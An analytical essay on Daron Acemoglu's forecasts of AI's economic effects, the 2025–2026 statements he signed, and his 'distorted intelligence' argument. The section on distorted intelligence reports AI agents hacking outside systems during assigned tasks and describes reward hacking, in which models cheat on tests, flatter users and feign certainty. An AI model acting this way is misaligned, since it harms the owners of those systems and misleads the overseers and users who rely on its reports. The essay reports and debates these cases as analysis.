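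The experiment is more convincing than the forecast. Acemoglu counts only 23% of exposed tasks as profitable to automate, while Merali counts all of them, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. That may be reasonable. But the formula uses a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A 175% rise in productivity cuts the time a task takes by about 64%, and putting 64% into the formula gives roughly 7%, not Merali's 20%. Restoring the 23% as well lowers the result to 1.7%.

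Even so, Merali's measurement counts against Acemoglu's 27%. An 81% rise in earnings per minute means the same work takes roughly 45% less time. Replacing 27% with 45%, and changing nothing else, would raise his forecast from 0.66% to 1.1%.

### The record to late 2026

The forecast runs to about 2034, so it is too early to judge, but there is now some evidence on its inputs. Measured savings on single tasks are larger than Acemoglu assumed, at least on short, well-defined ones. The tasks in Merali's study took 26 minutes on average. On those that required several steps and outside tools, the gain was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Merali's participants had only a chat window, however, so this result is weak evidence about the AI agents that firms now use.

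Firms have adopted AI quickly, with modest results so far. In executive surveys that the economist Nick Bloom presented in February, summarised by Princeton (2026), 78% of firms used some form of AI, but 91% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives thought AI had added 0.24% to sales over that period and expected it to add 2.25% over the next three years. Sales forecasts in the same surveys have been close to actual sales. Sales aren't TFP, but if the executives are roughly right, Acemoglu's total for the decade will look low well before 2034. Using Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard also found that workers' use of chatbots had so far had only small effects on their earnings and hours, as *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) notes.

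Economists disagree about whether official US statistics show an effect of AI. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in February 2026 that an AI take-off had become visible. Revised figures showed that employers had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from a first count of 584,000, while the economy kept growing. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* gives his estimate of productivity growth in 2025 as about 2.7%, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade. If AI caused half of that increase, it added about as much in 2025 as Acemoglu expects over ten years. Fortune (2026) also reported that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation.

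AI may have caused much less of the rise in productivity. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that output growth through 2025 barely differed from its pace in 2013–2019, while growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 points a year. That slowdown alone can raise output per hour, even without new technology, because each hour worked has more equipment behind it. However, the economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that a large upward revision showed signs of gains from AI.

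More revisions will follow, and they can be large. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) recounts that the US government first estimated 1996 productivity growth at 0.8% and eventually revised it to 2.7%. Acemoglu predicts an effect of about 0.06 percentage points a year, roughly a thirtieth of that revision. National statistics are therefore too imprecise to confirm his forecast, though they could show that it was badly wrong.

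His 2024 assumption that AI would not do major scientific work before 2034 has aged worst. It was wrong about mathematics within two years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, and link to OpenAI's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

That doesn't make the productivity forecast wrong, because a proof adds nothing to GDP until someone uses it to make something better or cheaper. Korinek and colleagues built faster research into their model and found that it raised labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The effect is small because research still has to wait for physical work such as experiments, and new ideas add up slowly. They consider their estimate a probable lower bound, and Acemoglu's forecast runs about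 four years longer than theirs. He may be roughly right to leave science out, but because of these delays, not the reason he gave.

Similar delays hold back ordinary office work. A lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to wait for court dates. In Merali's experiment, the strongest models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks, while people using models averaged about 4.3 regardless of how good the model was. Acemoglu's own example is dictation software, which was 95% accurate in 1997 but did little for consumers over the next two decades (July 2026 essay, translated in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化*, 2026). Moll and Imas agree with him that improvements in AI capability are slow to raise GDP, but they think 4% to 5% annual growth is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, far above what his forecast implies.

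Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. In June 2026 he still expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.55% over the next decade, with 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP up by 1% to 1.5%, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and he doubted this was near because current models do badly at too much of what real jobs involve.

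His formula supports the first point. With 20% of tasks exposed, even cutting labour costs to zero in all of them would yield only about 11%, so a much larger gain from automation would require AI that can do a much larger share of tasks. But this also means that his forecast depends on how far away AGI is. In 2023 he had complained that arguments about long-term threats confused the debate, but he later told Lichtenberg that AGI was "not just a theoretical issue".

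## What he signed and wrote in 2025 and 2026

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a shorter and much stricter statement, which Acemoglu signed. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". Business Today's *‘Father of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025) named him as a signatory the next day, and the institute's own release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on* (2026), lists him with three other Nobel laureates. About 65,000 people signed in the first weeks, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development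 of Superintelligence*.

The 2023 pause letter raised concerns about jobs and propaganda as well as loss of control, so people could sign it for the first two alone. The 2025 statement is a single sentence about superintelligence. The accompanying release has a list of concerns that begins with economic displacement and ends with human extinction, but the list is not part of the text people signed. The statement is therefore a surprising one for Acemoglu to sign, since in 2021 he had urged readers to stop worrying about superintelligence.

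He may have signed without changing his mind about the danger. The release carries comments from about a dozen signatories but none from him, so his reasons have to be inferred. The best clue is an essay that appeared in Prospect's *July 2025 issue* (2025) and later in a journal as *AI's biggest secret* (Acemoğlu, 2026). In it he complains that almost everyone in the industry treats AGI as inevitable and that the word "choice" is missing from the discussion. Refusing to build a technology is about as direct a choice as a society can make. Society also gives up little by refusing if the technology is far off, and he did not seem to expect an upheaval soon. That spring he was still forecasting that AI would add only 1.1% to 1.6% to US GDP in ten years, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in *A Nobel laureate on the economics of artificial intelligence* (Greenspun, 2025). The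 condition about public buy-in would also give voters a decision that companies now make alone.

If those were his reasons, the ban only partly addresses them. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A company could build nothing that meets that definition and still sell software that does most office jobs as well as an average employee, which would cause the displacement Acemoglu has warned about for years.

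### Harm from AI that works well

Much of Acemoglu's earlier criticism was of AI that does a mediocre job but still puts people out of work. In February 2026 he published a theoretical model, with Kong and Ozdaglar, in which AI that gives good advice causes harm. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case, and that each makes the other more useful.

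When a doctor works out a puzzling case herself, she learns about that patient and also learns a little that other doctors can use. Over many doctors and many cases, this builds up the general knowledge that all of them rely on. Most of that benefit, which economists call an externality, goes to other people, so she has no particular reason to count it when deciding how hard to think.

If she then gets an AI agent that makes good recommendations about individual patients, she reasonably thinks less about each case and stops making her small contribution to the general knowledge that doctors share. When many doctors do the same, that knowledge shrinks. Thinking hard about a case is then less useful, because there is less general knowledge to build on, so they put in still less effort. If people's effort responds strongly enough to its rewards and the AI is accurate enough, this can continue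 until general knowledge has vanished. Everyone then has excellent personal advice but lacks the shared knowledge that good decisions also need.

Welfare can therefore be highest when the AI is only moderately accurate, which Acemoglu and his co-authors see as a case for regulating what information AI agents provide. They also find that better ways of sharing and pooling what people learn always raise welfare in the model and make a collapse less likely.

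The paper shows that a collapse is possible under certain assumptions, but the result is theoretical, so it doesn't establish whether real people's effort is elastic enough or where the accuracy threshold lies. The most questionable assumption is that general knowledge comes from human effort. AI has begun to produce some of it, including mathematical proofs, and if AI adds to the stock faster than human contributions decline, the spiral need not start. The model seems more plausible for knowledge that people pick up on the job and pass on to colleagues, such as which treatments patients stick to.

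That same month he recorded *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), an interview for the podcast Me, Myself, and AI. His position there is compatible with the model, since the model concerns what very accurate agents could do in the long run. He took a similarly mixed view in Toronto that spring, according to The Logic's *Any huge productivity boom from AI will take longer than tech expects*. He called progress in AI "spell-binding", thought a slower boom was good news for anyone trying to regulate the companies, and warned that it would be "Goodbye to democracy" if developers did achieve AGI.

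### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Acemoglu signed a third public statement, this one written by economists. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and the first 200 or so signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed within the week.

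The statement is three short paragraphs long. The first reads, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." According to the second, this "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy, larger than the Industrial Revolution", in much less time, and could bring both risks, including large-scale job displacement, and major gains in living standards. Only the last paragraph is unconditional. It says that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand the economics of such AI and to build the institutions needed to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

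Acemoglu explained his signature in a post on X, which Noah Smith quotes at length on Noahpinion. The organisers had approached him with an earlier draft, which he did not feel he could sign, and he then "had a hand in revising it". He cared most about the ending, with which he agreed "wholeheartedly". He wrote that good AI has to complement people, and that this requires a change of course because the industry's pursuit of AGI amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

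He didn't say which words he had changed. Smith thinks Acemoglu probably supplied the part about steering, since that is the main idea of *Power and Progress*. That's plausible, but Brynjolfsson has also been calling for AI that complements people and could have written the line himself. Acemoglu might equally have asked for the "may" and the "could", since he expects AI to add about 1% to GDP and would have had trouble signing an unqualified prediction of something larger than the Industrial Revolution.

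His comments on the statement address only its last paragraph. In the launch release, he said he was happy to join a call to "redirect AI" to benefit workers and society. Korinek, in the same release, stressed speed, saying that societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, compared with the decades they had for steam and electricity. Acemoglu mentioned neither the speed nor the size of the transformation.

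Smith mainly complained that the signatories demanded action without naming any policy. He also doubted that action was urgent, since employment rates for Americans in their early twenties, and for those aged 25 to 54, are about where they were before ChatGPT. Perhaps, he suggested, governments should wait. Acemoglu largely accepts the facts, and he remarked a month later that employment in customer service has barely moved. But his case for acting early doesn't depend on damage already done. He had backed the pause letter partly because he feared that AI's direction was becoming locked in, and if so, it is easiest to change course before jobs are lost.

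### A change of mind, or a forecast with a tail

Three weeks before the statement came out, Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that AI would raise productivity by about 0.55% in a decade. In the same month as the statement, he published an essay, "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*. In the Chinese translation on Huxiu, he asks readers to temper their excitement about AI and their extreme fear of it, because both mislead people about how to develop it. He expects the effects to come slowly. He points out that New York and London had central power stations by 1881, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. He also repeats his estimate that AI will replace no more than 5% of human work in ten years, which rests on the same reasoning as his productivity forecast.

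It is reasonable to think he was changing his mind. In the essay he says he made the 5% estimate two years earlier and concedes that models have since developed much faster than he and many others expected. The day after the statement, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that Acemoglu had said 10% job displacement within a decade was likely. The two figures measure different things, but if AI takes over 5% of the work, employers need roughly 5% fewer people for the same output, so 10% looks like an upward revision. The higher figure may instead include people who soon find another job, or whose employers lose out to competitors that use AI.

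The other possibility is that he still expects a modest effect but worries about a much bigger one. He qualified his forecast in the essay, writing that nobody can know in advance how fast the models will develop. In June he told Lichtenberg that the Fortune 500 should hope he is right about AI's limited usefulness. If 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find work, he said, history suggested there would be revolutions. He discussed this outcome, which is far outside his central estimate, in the same interview in which he gave the 0.55% figure.

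On this second reading, Acemoglu can consistently sign the statement and keep his forecast, as long as the forecast describes the most likely outcome and not the average. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI adds 1.25% to GDP in ten years and a 10% chance that it adds 50%. (These are not Acemoglu's numbers. Neither the statement nor his post about it includes a probability.) The most likely outcome is 1.25%, but the average is about 6%. Acemoglu's method multiplies together a best guess for each input, so it does produce an estimate of the most likely outcome. But readers can easily mistake that estimate for a full account of what to expect, and Lichtenberg introduced the 0.55% as what AI "will actually deliver".

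The second reading fits the record better. "May" and "could" are weak enough that a person can accept them while thinking the transformation unlikely. He also had an independent reason to sign, because he had wanted to redirect AI long before he thought it very capable. In 2021 he had doubted the models themselves, but by July his opinion of them had clearly changed. The essay's argument is that good models aren't enough, since firms also need applications built on them and the reliability to handle the last few difficult cases.

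He was blunter in August, when he said in Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* (2026) that you would need "your head in the sand" to call AI a stochastic parrot. He was criticizing part of the political left, which he said would refuse any argument that AI has capabilities. He was equally impatient with those who believe that everything will work out, and said he was "very worried that things won't work out if we don't change things ...". He said the newest models had made real advances in comprehension, coding and mathematics, but still needed "a lot of detailed babysitting", and that he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding.

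### Distorted intelligence

That summer, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside systems while pursuing tasks they had been given. In September, Acemoglu argued in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (Acemoglu, 2026) that this happened because the companies were training capable models badly. Many people had instead taken it as a sign that AI was becoming too powerful to control. Social Europe republished the article as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026).

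Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. The scores, such as user approval, engagement, standard test results and the share of simple tasks completed, are imperfect measures of what people want. A model that learns to maximise them may also learn to cheat on the test, flatter the user or sound certain when it is wrong. Acemoglu compares this with social media, where companies also chased growth and a few narrow measures. For support he cites Anthropic, which attributed its own incidents to "recklessness", meaning a readiness to do harm to finish a task.

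He also writes that companies make a model better at law or coding by adjusting the whole model again instead of building a separate one for that field. Each round may lead to overfitting, meaning that the model learns to score well on a particular measure in ways that make it worse elsewhere. The result would be "a brittle house of cards" that grows more likely to fail as people demand more from it. In the Norwegian version, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan* (2026), he compares AI to a car with a fine engine whose steering and brakes don't work, whereas most people, he writes, imagine a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel.

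According to Social Europe's summary, his remedy is for developers to use simpler measures that are harder to game, and to confine models to clearly defined domains such as legal work so that narrow training in one field can't cause trouble in others.

The first part of the diagnosis is well founded, and AI safety researchers have studied it for years as reward hacking. The second is a guess, and he admits that the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure. It is also hard to reconcile with his praise for AI proofs in August, because he lists advanced mathematics among the skills that companies add this way. Researchers could test the idea by training a model intensively in one field and measuring whether it behaves worse in unrelated ones.

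Acemoglu also writes in the article that he has seen no convincing sign that people will lose control of the models, provided that "they are better trained and monitored". In 2023 he had said, without that condition, that he wasn't worried. By his account, companies are failing to meet it. He says that preventing rogue superintelligence and making AI serve society as a whole both matter, but calls the first "the more urgent challenge". He still asks whose objectives AI should follow, and notes that AI leaders have very different interests from American workers, but he no longer treats the risk of losing control as a distraction.

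### The exchange with Gans

In early October Acemoglu began posting a daily question about AI on X. Joshua Gans, the economist who had been annoyed by Acemoglu's paper on pro-worker AI, answered all seven. With Acemoglu's agreement, he collected the questions and answers in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). The first question was whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence.

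Gans thought this a false choice. Nick Bostrom had described the danger of an agent that does forbidden things in pursuit of a badly specified measure. In his thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Such a machine is "super AND distorted", and Gans pointed out that this is the traditional concern of the AI safety literature.

He is right, at least about what matters in practice. Acemoglu's answer depends on how he defines intelligence. He says that pursuing goals autonomously isn't intelligence, because plants and insects do it too, and that intelligence is general-purpose, holistic and usually well adapted to its surroundings. By that definition, a badly distorted system can't be superintelligent. But a system that plans and hacks better than any person would be dangerous whatever we called it, and more dangerous as its abilities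 grew.

Gans's second objection was to the remedy, which he described as putting "walls on use" instead of guardrails in training, much as laboratories contain dangerous pathogens. (This leaves out Acemoglu's call for better measures, which would change training.) He argued that walls would be "basically anti-experimentation". People discovered most of what they now do with AI by trying things, and under such rules they might never have heard of it. Only a few large organisations would be able to experiment, an odd result given Acemoglu's worry about concentrated power. Gans would rather deal with problems as they appear, since societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions".

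The objection is strong against a rule that only single-purpose models may exist, but weaker against the version Acemoglu himself calls more realistic, in which companies build applications for one field that use only some of a general model's abilities. Gans admits to a bias and expects that All Day TA, an AI teaching-assistant business, would be forbidden. But the rules might well allow it, since a tool that answers students' questions about their course seems to stay within a defined domain. The comparison with people is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a reckless employee does damage in one office and can go to prison, while a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy at once.

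Acemoglu's second question was about who should decide. He wrote that AI is "potentially very important and transformative" and that a democratic society can't leave the direction of something so important to experts. Gans had already granted part of this in his first answer. He wrote that people always choose the objectives that developers train into a model and impose their judgement on everyone else, sometimes without anyone noticing.

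Acemoglu also listed arguments against his own view: polarisation has damaged democratic decision-making, most citizens don't understand AI well enough, competition restrains the companies, and their leaders are ethical enough to trust. He found much of this unconvincing, and replied to the point about polarisation that big decisions sometimes bring societies together. The superintelligence statement is some evidence for that, since Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it. The evidence is limited, though, because agreeing on what to forbid is easier than agreeing on what companies should build instead.
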